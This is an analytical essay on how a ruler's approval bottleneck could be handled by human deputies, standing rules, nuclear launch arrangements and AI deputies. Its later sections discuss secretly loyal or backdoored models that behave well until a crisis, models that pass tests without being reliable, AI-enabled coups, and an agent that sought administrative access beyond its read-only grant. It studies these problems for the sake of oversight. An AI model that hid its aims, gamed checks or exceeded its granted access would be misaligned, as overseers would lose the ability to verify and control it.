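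Short terms stop deputies from building a personal following. Suppose a new deputy works at half speed for the first three months while he learns the job. If he leaves after six months, he has lost a quarter of a full term's work, so the ruler needs a third more deputies. With two-year terms she needs only about 7% more. She can pay for the extra deputies, but constant rotation also prevents the trust that mission command depends on, because officers who have just met will ask permission where old colleagues would have acted.

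When deputies are divided by subject, each sees only part of the situation. If the ruler splits her 110 approvers into ten groups of eleven, each with its own subject and queue, the average wait before a review rises from eight seconds to about four minutes. That is still quick, but requests that belong to several subjects take much longer. If the police, army and transport groups must each agree in turn, one request takes about half an hour, and longer if any of them sends it back.

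The delays therefore fall mostly on unusual events. A riot at a port during a cyber attack would concern several groups at once, fall outside most mandates and reach deputies who had never worked together. The ruler could appoint one person to take charge, but that person would need authority over the police, the army and the communications network, and the divisions were meant to prevent anyone from holding all three. She could also take charge herself, but she can make only ten decisions an hour.

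## What do nuclear launch arrangements show about rules and deputies?

Nuclear launch is a long-standing case of one approver facing a deadline of minutes. A president has a single decision to make rather than a queue of them, but may have very little time to make it. American and Soviet planners tried deputies, standing rules and mixtures of the two, and enough of the record is now public to see where some of these arrangements went wrong.

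### From warning to order

A missile fired from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes what would happen in that time. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and officers at two military headquarters would judge whether the warning was real. Ground radars could confirm it about ten minutes after launch. The president would join a conference on a secure line, hear a short briefing and choose from a book of prepared strikes, which an officer always carries near him. He would prove his identity with a code. The Pentagon's command centre could send the order a minute later, and land-based missiles, which nobody could recall, could take off two minutes after that.

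Estimates of how long he would have to think vary widely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US group that works to reduce nuclear risks, puts it at two or three minutes at best in one timeline and at most twelve minutes in another paper. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, estimated roughly six minutes in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, and Knight-Boyle estimates less than ten.

The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that obtains declassified records, cites a 1975 RAND report which estimated that land-based missiles would reach a high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If an attack took thirty minutes to arrive, he would have to decide by about minute 23 to get the missiles clear. If officers called him at minute ten, when the radars had confirmed the warning, he would have about thirteen minutes, part of which would go to finding him, connecting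 his advisers and briefing him.

The deadline exists only because the United States wants to be able to fire its land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. Submarines at sea would survive, so the president could instead retaliate after the attack.

### Why one person decides

Presidential control began as a way to prevent nuclear use. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, General George Marshall wrote on a memo that the army must not release another bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 the National Security Council made that control formal policy. The weapons had no locks at the time, so anyone who held one could set it off. President Truman said he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use one.

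During the Cold War, planners came to value the president's sole authority to order a launch for its speed, since one person can respond to a surprise attack faster than a committee. The president need not consult anyone. He may ask for advice, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), his military advisers must then transmit and implement his orders. Officers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, but Knight-Boyle points out that only those at the command centre and Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know enough to recognise one. The crews in underground launch centres would not know why the order was given.

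Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work without his order. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. The Pentagon accepts both duties in a statement quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but many measures that serve one harm the other. A lock that stops a thief from setting off a weapon also stops a loyal crew who have lost contact with whoever holds the code.

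The launch rule for land-based missiles is a compromise. Each squadron of fifty missiles has five launch crews of two officers. A crew casts one vote when both officers turn their keys together, and two votes launch the missiles. One rogue crew therefore can't launch them alone, and two crews can still launch them if the other three refuse.

| Votes needed | Chance that a valid order works | Chance of a launch without one |
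|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 1 in 200 |
| 2 of 5 | 81% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 1 in a million billion |

Requiring two votes instead of one gives up some reliability for a very large gain in safety. But the calculation assumes that the crews go wrong independently. If a forged order fooled one crew, it would probably fool all five, so extra votes would add little protection.

### Eisenhower's deputies

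In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to get a president's order to distant forces. An attack could have killed the president or cut him off before he could decide how to respond. President Eisenhower therefore delegated some authority to use nuclear weapons in advance, a practice known as predelegation. In 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory, and in 1959 he approved broader instructions for a few top commanders.

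Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes the limits on commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons without the president's approval. They could do so only in response to major attacks, such as missiles fired at the United States from a submarine or a large assault on major American forces abroad, and only until they could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower wanted just six or seven people to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. According to other records released by the National Security Archive, a commander also had to make every effort to consult the president first, as far as he could without losing his command. If the Soviets attacked only forces overseas, he could strike the attackers but not Soviet territory.

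On paper this was a careful standing rule with a trigger, limits and an expiry, and an experienced officer would judge whether the facts fitted it. The Atlantic commander's instructions, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, also told him to warn his bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets. Missiles removed that safeguard because they could not be recalled after launch.

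The rule still had gaps. Burr notes that the instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks, so a sudden conventional invasion of West Germany could have let the American commander there start a nuclear war. Eisenhower also didn't want commanders to pass the authority down without his approval, but Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific forces as a RAND analyst, later wrote that the commander in Hawaii had done so. Communications between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of every day, so the emergency condition held daily, and the commander's subordinates regularly lost contact with Hawaii too. If Ellsberg was right, far more than six or seven officers could at times have used nuclear weapons on their own judgment.

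In January 1961, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who couldn't reach the president might start a thermonuclear war, but Kennedy kept the instructions that allowed this.

### Orders for a dead president

By 1964 the instructions had the code name "Furtherance". *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reveals what they required if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. This rule gave the deputies enormous power but little discretion in using it.

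The rule was also out of date. Eisenhower's instructions treated "Sino-Soviet forces" as one enemy, but by the late 1960s China and the Soviet Union were openly hostile to each other. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changes, and his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the existing orders dangerous. Johnson agreed. The new orders let commanders choose a limited response against the right country and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. It isn't clear why this took until the last months of Johnson's presidency. The orders were so secret that even people who wrote top-secret studies of the command system couldn't discuss them, so few people must have been able to notice the fault.

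Presidents gradually withdrew the delegated powers. Knight-Boyle dates the end of the last formal delegation, for air defence, to 1992, and notes that submarine crews could technically launch on their own until 1997. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that leaders came to think the risks outweighed the benefits. Better warning and communications also reduced their need for deputies. The practice may not have ended completely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, unnamed sources told reporters in 1998 that parts of it survived, and the government has never publicly settled the question.

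### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union relied more on a machine. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, went into service in 1985. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes how it worked:

1. It did nothing unless someone had switched it on.
2. Once on, it looked for signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, lists its evidence as ground tremors, light and air pressure.
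3. If it found such signs, it checked whether it still had a link to the General Staff. If the link held and no more signs of attack came for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it assumed that someone was alive to give orders, and shut down.
4. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

Beudot puts three officers there. If they went ahead, command missiles would fly over the country and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which could then launch even if their own crews were dead.

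On this account, people still decided whether to switch the system on and whether to launch at the end. The system determined whether an attack had happened and whether the leadership was gone, judgments Eisenhower had left to his commanders. The officers in the bunker could have refused to launch, but they would have had little to go on except the system's output. Whoever set the sensor thresholds and the waiting time would have had much of the real authority.

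Even the officers may not have had a real decision to make. *The Dead Hand* (2009), an article on declassified interviews with former Soviet officials, reports that some doubted the system was ever fully deployed, while others raised the possibility that it could launch without human approval. RAND lists a false reading by Perimeter among three main routes to an accidental nuclear war. A false reading is unlikely in peacetime because the system requires both an explosion and a dead communication line. But in a large conventional war, when the system would most likely be switched on, heavy bombing could cause explosions and cut lines at once.

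Perimeter may nevertheless have given Soviet leaders more time. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a former Soviet official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, who said its purpose was to "cool down all these hotheads". A leader who expects retaliation even if he dies has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because he can wait to see whether the missiles are real. The argument is plausible, but no public evidence shows that any Soviet leader behaved more patiently because of the system.

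### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

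Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and the ground radars had shown nothing. The number of missiles reported can greatly change the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an American attack that night was one in 1,000, and the chance of the new system falsely reporting five missiles was one in 10,000. If any attack would certainly have produced such a report, the chance that the alarm was real was 91%. If only one attack in a hundred would have begun with so few missiles, the chance was 9%.

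Petrov could apply that knowledge without a rule, whereas an engineer could have written it into the software only if someone had thought of it beforehand. Waiting also gave the radars time to pick up any real missiles.

Petrov's case alone can't show how often a human pause helps. He didn't control any missiles, and his superiors might have dismissed the alarm if he had passed it on as real. Much of the detail comes from his own later interviews, in which he said he had been far from certain. Another officer might have followed the manual. People also cause false alarms. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii pushed the wrong button and warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a text message correcting the mistake, longer than a missile from Russia would take to arrive.

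### More time, or a second signature

In 2018 Congress asked for a study of how to give the president more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) recommended earlier warning, better-trained advisers, and forces and communications more able to survive an attack, so that waiting would be less risky. It advised against giving up the ability to launch quickly, because this would remove an option in extreme cases and signal its absence to adversaries.

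William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the analyst Tom Collina want to go further, by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option to launch on warning. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon planner, told Knight-Boyle that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being turned off. He also expects that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whichever finished first would be tempted to strike. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) also wanted to end launch on warning, but combined this with a command system that could keep working after an attack. That deals with the cause of the hurry, because a president who knows his orders will still get through tomorrow can wait.

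Requiring a second signature guards against a different danger, a president who orders a strike without good reason. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that the secretary of defence certify that an order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. A 2025 House bill would require the defence secretary's certification for any first strike, and another bill would require approval from Congress.

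Knight-Boyle objects that the second official might be dead or out of reach, that the president would have appointed him, and that an unelected person's veto over the commander-in-chief is constitutionally doubtful. The difficulty of reaching him is a serious problem for retaliation. If he could be reached within ten minutes only nine times in ten, the requirement would block one valid order in ten. The problem is much smaller for a first strike, which can usually wait an hour. Knight-Boyle replies that if only first strikes needed a second official, people would argue about whether an attack was under way, which is a fair concern in borderline cases.

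Officials have tried informally to add a second check on presidential launch orders. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or Henry Kissinger. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar request in the last days of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man had the authority to stop an order. Their requests would have worked only if officers were willing to delay one, and a ruler who feared such officers could replace them.

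### Promises about human control

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress adopted a related policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions but keep a human in the loop.

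The American policy of 2022 keeps a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, while the sentence agreed with China covers only the decision itself. A president with six minutes to decide could make the choice himself and still depend on software for everything he knew about the attack.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says it is unclear whether either country has acted on the 2024 statement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen, repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The passage the research service quotes mentions neither AI nor human control. A promise of human control would be hard to check in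 any case, because an inspector can count missile silos but can't easily see what software does inside another country's command system.

### What carries over to AI operations

The United States spends heavily so that one person, the president, can decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Congressional Budget Office expects the nuclear command system to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, and planners constantly update the strike options. An approver who receives 1,000 requests an hour can't prepare like this for each one.

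The approver could still copy the president's book of prepared options and choose among plans that specialists had already worked out. As with standing rules, this would give more influence to the people who write the plans. When President Carter complained that the book was too complicated for a quick decision, officials simplified it, and a military aide to President Clinton later compared it to a breakfast menu. In a more extreme case, the first detailed memo Truman read about the atomic bomb, in 1945, was written on the assumption that the target was Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as a decision not to upset the existing plans.

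The AI equivalent of a survivable nuclear force is an agent that can pause halfway through a job without damage. A late answer then does less harm, so the approver has less need for a deputy.

Emergency predelegation suits a leader who seldom fails to respond in time, and it would work badly for a ruler who must approve an AI's requests. The commander in Hawaii was out of contact for part of every day, so his emergency power became a routine one. A ruler who received 1,000 requests in an ordinary hour and had time for ten would leave 99% of them unanswered, and the authority would pass to deputies permanently.

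Mistakes are easier to find and fix in routine AI operations than in nuclear launch arrangements. A rule that governs thousands of payments a day soon produces errors that people can correct, if someone is looking for them. No country has ever fired nuclear missiles in war, so nobody knows how often these launch arrangements would fail, and the "Furtherance" orders stayed in force for years before anyone corrected them. Ordinary decisions are therefore safer to delegate than nuclear ones, but this doesn't help with a coup, an invasion or any other act where a ruler would have no second chance.

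## Could AI deputies free a ruler from both?

Standing rules fail when something unforeseen happens, and human deputies can disobey. An AI deputy might avoid both problems. It could judge a case that no rule covers, and it would have no family, faction or pension to protect. It could also work through a file in seconds.

### A workforce loyal to one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the strongest political case for this in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. If AI systems could do all the work of the soldiers and officials on whom a ruler now depends, whoever controlled the systems' training could make them obey one person. The report estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies, if the systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. Each copy would work around the clock and might do a month's thinking in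 a day.

A system that works thirty times as fast as a person can do a six-minute review in twelve seconds. The ruler who needed 600 human deputies to handle 1,000 requests an hour could handle them with four copies of that system.

Davidson and his colleagues don't expect AI systems to be loyal to leaders by default, because developers will face pressure to make them follow the law. They describe ways it could happen anyway. In one scenario, a country under military threat buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. The robots then sometimes obey the head of state's illegal orders. In another, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the government and demands that they prioritize his directives. Officials resign in protest, and the systems take over their jobs.

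The ruler might not need the loyalty of the whole force. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview, Davidson explains that military coups often succeed with a minority of the troops, because soldiers want to be on the winning side and go along once they think everyone else has. He thinks it would be enough if 10% of an automated force were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He adds that an aspiring autocrat today needs an ideology that supporters can believe in, but AI systems wouldn't need one.

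*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to ordinary government. States have needed their citizens' labour, taxes and military service, which has kept even harsh governments partly responsive to what people need. If AI removed this dependence, governments would become less responsive, even without a coup.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than today's. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level. The argument also mainly concerns whether other people could stop the ruler, and it doesn't cover how the systems would know what the ruler wanted in each case.

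### Copies of one person's judgement

Dwarkesh Patel suggests a way around this in *What fully automated firms will look like* (Dwarkesh Podcast). Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, so Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an "AI Sundar". The copies could review every change to the company's code and conduct every negotiation, limited only by the supply of chips. Patel sees no principal-agent problem inside such a firm, meaning nobody in it would pursue aims different from the firm's. A central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything the copies saw.

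Patel gives only a 25% chance that such firms will work roughly this way, and one of his predictions would be a serious problem for a ruler. He expects the principal-agent problem to get worse between the AI managers, who know everything, and the outside shareholders, who know almost nothing. The human ruler would be in the shareholders' position, relying on her copies' reports to know what was happening across the country.

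Suppose she tries it anyway. Her deputies learn from a record of her past decisions, settle most of the 24,000 requests that arrive each day, and send her any that they can't confidently match to her views. She can review 100 a day. If the deputies send her one request in 480, she gets 50 hard cases and can also check 50 of the deputies' decisions, picked at random.

Before she starts, she would want to know how well the copies match her. She could hold back 3,000 of her past decisions and count how often a deputy agrees with them, but she has to look at the refusals separately. If she approved 97% of those requests, a deputy that approved everything would score 97% and never stop anything. If a deputy refuses 81 of the 90 requests she refused, it misses one in ten.

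The record also has the fewest examples of unusual matters. A year of 100 decisions a day gives 36,500 examples, but perhaps only one concerns a mutinous regiment. A deputy trained on the record would therefore be less reliable on the cases that could end her rule than on routine ones such as building permits.

### What a sample can tell her

After the deputies start work, she depends on her random checks. Counting any decision that she would have made differently as an error, the chance that her checks include at least one is:

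chance = 1 − (1 − share of decisions that are wrong)^(number checked)

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions a day | Chance that 100 checks include one | Chance that she notices, if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 240 | 63% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 2.4 | 1% | 0.5% |

A hundred checks take her two days. If she finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, which could still mean up to 720 wrong decisions a day. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 checks without an error, which take two months. For an error rate below one in a million, she needs three million such checks, which take more than 160 years.

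The last column of the table may be too optimistic. Only 13.6% of the testers Anthropic paid to work with its coding agent refused a plainly dangerous command. If the ruler recognised errors at that rate and her deputies had a 1% error rate, she would have only a 13% chance of catching at least one error in 100 checks. Hiroki Naito adds in *Flow-by-Flow* that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so the ruler would probably miss a larger share of errors as her deputies improved.

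Random checks work best on errors that are frequent and do fairly similar amounts of harm. Most errors in building permits are like that, and she can live with 24 a day while she tracks down the cause. But a single approval that puts a disloyal officer in charge of the capital's garrison may be the only error that matters all year, and she has a one in 480 chance of checking it. Even if the deputies made one such error every day, she would have only a 53% chance of checking any of them within a year.

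She can improve these odds by focusing her checks on the requests with the most at stake. If 240 of the day's requests involve troops, police or very large sums, and she spends all 50 checks on those, her chance of seeing a particular bad one among them rises from 0.2% to 21%. But someone has to sort the requests, and if the deputies do it, a faulty one can label the garrison appointment as routine staffing.

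Deliberate errors are worse, because the sampling calculation assumes that wrong decisions are scattered at random. If someone had built a deputy to favour a particular general, it could follow the ruler's wishes in everything else and depart from them only in a crisis, when she had no time to check. Even if she had sampled a thousand decisions from quiet months and found no errors, she could not infer from them how the deputy would decide in the crisis.

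Copies of an AI deputy also tend to make the same mistake. A smuggler who finds wording that misleads one copy can use it on all of them until somebody notices, whereas bribing one of 600 human deputies helps him only when that deputy happens to get his file. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad requests, three reviewers with independent weaknesses would together miss 0.1%. But if the second and third each missed 80% of the bad requests that got past the reviewers before them, the three would together miss 6.4%. Among 480 bad requests a day, that is about 31, compared with one every two days if their weaknesses were independent.

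Shared errors are at least easier to correct. Once the ruler finds a mistake, a single correction reaches every copy, whereas 600 officials would need retraining and some would ignore it. AI deputies should therefore improve quickly at the kinds of request where mistakes are often discovered.

### Who checks the checker?

If the ruler has too little time to check the deputies, she could have another AI system do it. Naito objects that this system also makes mistakes, so something must check it in turn, and the chain ends with a human reviewer who has limited time.

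The best reply is that the person at the end can test the checker instead of repeating its work. She can give it 1,000 requests that she knows are bad. If it stops 990, she has a fair estimate of how often it fails on such requests, and she can read the ten it missed in an hour. Her workload depends on the size of the test, not on the number of requests in the country. She would need ten days to confirm that all 1,000 requests were bad, but she could reuse them for every new version of the checker, as long as nobody trained it on them.

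This answers Naito's objection for familiar kinds of error, which probably account for most of the work. It doesn't cover kinds of bad request that nobody thought to include, and a system that could tell the test from real work could pass without being reliable.

Naito also assumes that a person has to answer for the result. A patent examiner does, but an autocrat may answer to no court and could accept whatever an unverified checker lets through. She would still suffer if it let through a plot against her. Harm can also increase even as checking improves. In Naito's example, applications to an agency triple while the error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half.

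### Can she tell whether they are loyal?

The ruler would find an AI deputy's loyalty harder to test than its accuracy. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains why the usual remedies for an unreliable agent work poorly with such a deputy. Monitoring an agent requires observing and understanding what it is doing. Using rewards and punishments requires knowing what motivates it, or assuming that it responds to human incentives. The paper adds that researchers still find it hard to measure how far a capable, general-purpose system's aims differ from its user's.

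*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further on punishment. It argues that a state can't try or jail a language model as it can a human criminal, and that "machine loyalty" only simulates loyalty. It predicts that regimes will blame humans for what their AI systems do, which would leave the cause unaddressed.

An AI deputy can be useful to a ruler without being loyal in the way a person is. She threatens her generals because they have ambitions of their own, and a system that reliably did what she wanted would need no threats. She could switch off or retrain one that disobeyed, but only after she noticed, and threats of punishment would not deter it in the meantime.

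Secret loyalty is the most dangerous case. Davidson and his colleagues cite demonstrations in which researchers trained models to hide their aims until they could act on them. The deception in those models is basic and easy to discover, and building in a secret loyalty takes so much technical work that a company would currently struggle to do it to a prominent model without anyone noticing. Davidson and his colleagues expect this to become easier once AI systems develop AI themselves. Auditors might then lack access to the training data, or have weaker AI than the company they audit.

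Rulers have never been able to verify a general's loyalty either, and AI deputies can be tested in ways that generals can't. A ruler could make 10,000 copies of an AI deputy and put each through a different staged coup. She could also buy systems from rival companies and have them examine each other. These tests might make AI deputies more trustworthy than generals, but she can't run them alone. She would need people or systems that understood AI better than she did, and she would have to trust their report.

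Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no one person can use it to seize power. An autocrat would have reason to follow the same advice, because it would protect her from a supplier's hidden control. But it would also give several companies influence over her forces, which a personal ruler would presumably want to avoid.

### Do AI systems stay within their authority?

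An AI deputy also has to stay within the authority it is given, and current agents sometimes try to exceed theirs. Anthropic's screening software has stopped an agent that sought full administrative control when its user had asked for read-only access. In August 2026, the software blocked about one agent decision in 47,000.

If a ruler's deputies attempted something dangerous at the same rate, 24,000 requests a day would produce one attempt every two days, or five a day if each request took ten decisions. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the software may miss some dangerous actions and block some harmless ones.

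An agent may exceed its assignment without being disloyal, for example by breaking a limit because that seems to be the quickest way to finish the job. The difference may not matter much to a ruler, since a deputy that exceeded its authority over the army could start a war while trying to serve her.

### The people behind the machines

A ruler who used AI deputies would depend on the engineers who train them, guard the computers they run on, and install new versions. Someone who could alter a deputy without permission would have more power than any single official, because the change would affect every decision its copies made.

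Davidson and his colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the greatest danger. In their account, a chief executive first replaces employees with AI systems that obey him. He then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty on until his systems are running parts of the army. A ruler who bought these systems to replace her generals would unknowingly be relying on the chief executive, whom she never appointed.

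Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leadership, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that the Communist Party fears someone inside or outside its ranks could use AI to take its power. He expects the Party to place people in government agencies and companies who can stop the systems. He said he was "all but certain" that a person or team at the AI company DeepSeek could already shut its systems down, but he inferred this from the presence of such teams at every major Chinese internet company, and it is not documented. If he is right, these people could also shut down AI that the regime relies on for protection.

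One reply is that a ruler can watch a few hundred engineers more easily than hundreds of thousands of soldiers. She can pay them well, split them into groups and forbid anyone to make a change alone. Suppose there are 200, and each has a 0.1% chance of attempting sabotage in a given year. If any one of them can do it alone, the chance that at least one tries is 18% a year. If they work in 100 fixed pairs and both members have to take part, the chance that any pair tries is one in 10,000 a year. Both figures are correct only if the engineers turn against her independently, but conspirators usually recruit one another.

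A small group also differs from an army in how much a few traitors can do. A handful can't do much when a task needs most of an army's members, but with AI deputies a handful may be enough. So replacing many weak human deputies with a few powerful ones leaves the ruler with fewer people to fear, but each of them could do more damage.

Forethought's argument suggests that AI systems could eventually do the engineers' work as well. The ruler would then have nobody left who understood the systems and was independent of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns of a milder version in public administration. Once AI has replaced human expertise, a government that wants to take a task back no longer has the people who knew how to do it. The ruler could keep a reserve of trained officials who regularly decide real cases, but she would then be keeping some of the human deputies she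 had hoped to do without.

### Does AI favour central control?

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the knowledge it needs exists only in the minds of people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this argument by turning local knowledge into data that a head office can collect and by letting the head office process far more of it.

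Their model has N local managers and a headquarters that can coordinate only K of their operations at once. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by a factor λ. Managers also keep some ability to work without headquarters, which the model represents as a share α of the value that the effort has with headquarters' help but without coordination. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever:

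λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose 100 managers could each keep half the value alone (α = 0.5). If headquarters can handle only ten operations, this condition favours central ownership only when coordination makes the extra effort more than 15 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the threshold falls to 1.5 times. Central control can still be better when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

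Some businesses moved in this direction long before current AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples, and the shop manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart's head office used a satellite network to track sales at every store and decided what each would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite studies that link spending on information technology to larger firms and more concentrated industries, but they caution that past trends may not continue under more powerful AI.

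Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions that favour local decisions. People on the spot may notice things that nobody can record, such as a hint of fear in someone's voice. AI trained on past data may do badly in rare situations. A distant controller may be too slow when a drone has milliseconds to react, and no set of instructions can cover everything that might happen, even if every participant is a machine. Laws or public preferences may also keep people in charge, as with judges and pilots. They expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, although local decisions may remain valuable in turbulent periods.

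Some of these conditions would affect a ruler differently from a company. Laws that require a human judge are a weak obstacle to someone who can change them. If she could put a loyal copy of her AI deputy on the drone, she wouldn't have to trust a local commander to react quickly, although the copy might have to act while out of contact with her. Rare situations remain a serious problem, because they include revolts and surprise attacks.

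The model also concerns a headquarters, which need not be a person. AI can raise the number of operations that the centre handles from ten to 100 without giving the ruler any more time. So the argument gives good reason to expect more central control, but it leaves open whether the ruler or the systems around her would exercise it.

### Does the bottleneck limit personal rule at all?

Hadshar thinks that what a small group can do today is limited largely by its need for other people's cooperation. Anyone who wants to stage a coup, run Amazon or invade a country needs many willing helpers. If AI could do their work, that limit would disappear. On this view, a ruler's slow reading would be a minor inconvenience, because she could set broad aims and let the systems work out the rest.

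The historian Stephen Kotkin doubts that technology can rescue an unpopular regime. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in July 2025 that repression always needs people to carry it out, and that they can stop. In 1917 the Russian army was ordered to shoot striking workers in the capital. Many of the soldiers were peasants from the same villages as the workers, and they decided not to fire. Kotkin compares such moments to a bank run, because a regime can look solid until everyone loses confidence in it at once. He also recalls that Soviet leaders in the 1970s and 1980s hoped in vain that computers would repair their planned economy without political reform.

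Kotkin's history is good evidence about governments that rely on human soldiers. But he says himself that the repressive apparatus is people, not AI, so his history can't settle what would happen if AI replaced them. Whether Kotkin or Hadshar is right about a future ruler depends on how much human work the ruler would still need. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after widespread discontent, partly because the country couldn't function without the rest of society's cooperation. A regime with robot soldiers but human farmers, doctors and power-station crews would still face some of that pressure.

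Hadshar and Davidson mainly ask whether anyone could stop the ruler, while Naito's limit applies to how much she decides herself. Overloaded approval does little to protect people from her if her systems are obedient. But if she could review 100 of 24,000 daily requests, she would personally look at about 0.4% of them, however loyal her deputies were. For the rest, her rule would be personal only as far as the deputies' judgement matched hers.

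Power could also become concentrated without the ruler holding it. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies that each run a million copies of their best one to three models. About ten "minds" would then decide almost everything. He thinks nobody can currently choose those minds' values, because researchers don't yet know how to give AI systems the aims people intend.

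A ruler who took that risk seriously might keep the bottleneck on purpose. Shih expects China's Communist Party to do so when it uses AI to produce content for the public. Patel suggested that developers could train the AI not to say certain things, but Shih answered that the Party would want a human to check everything even if the system were well trained.
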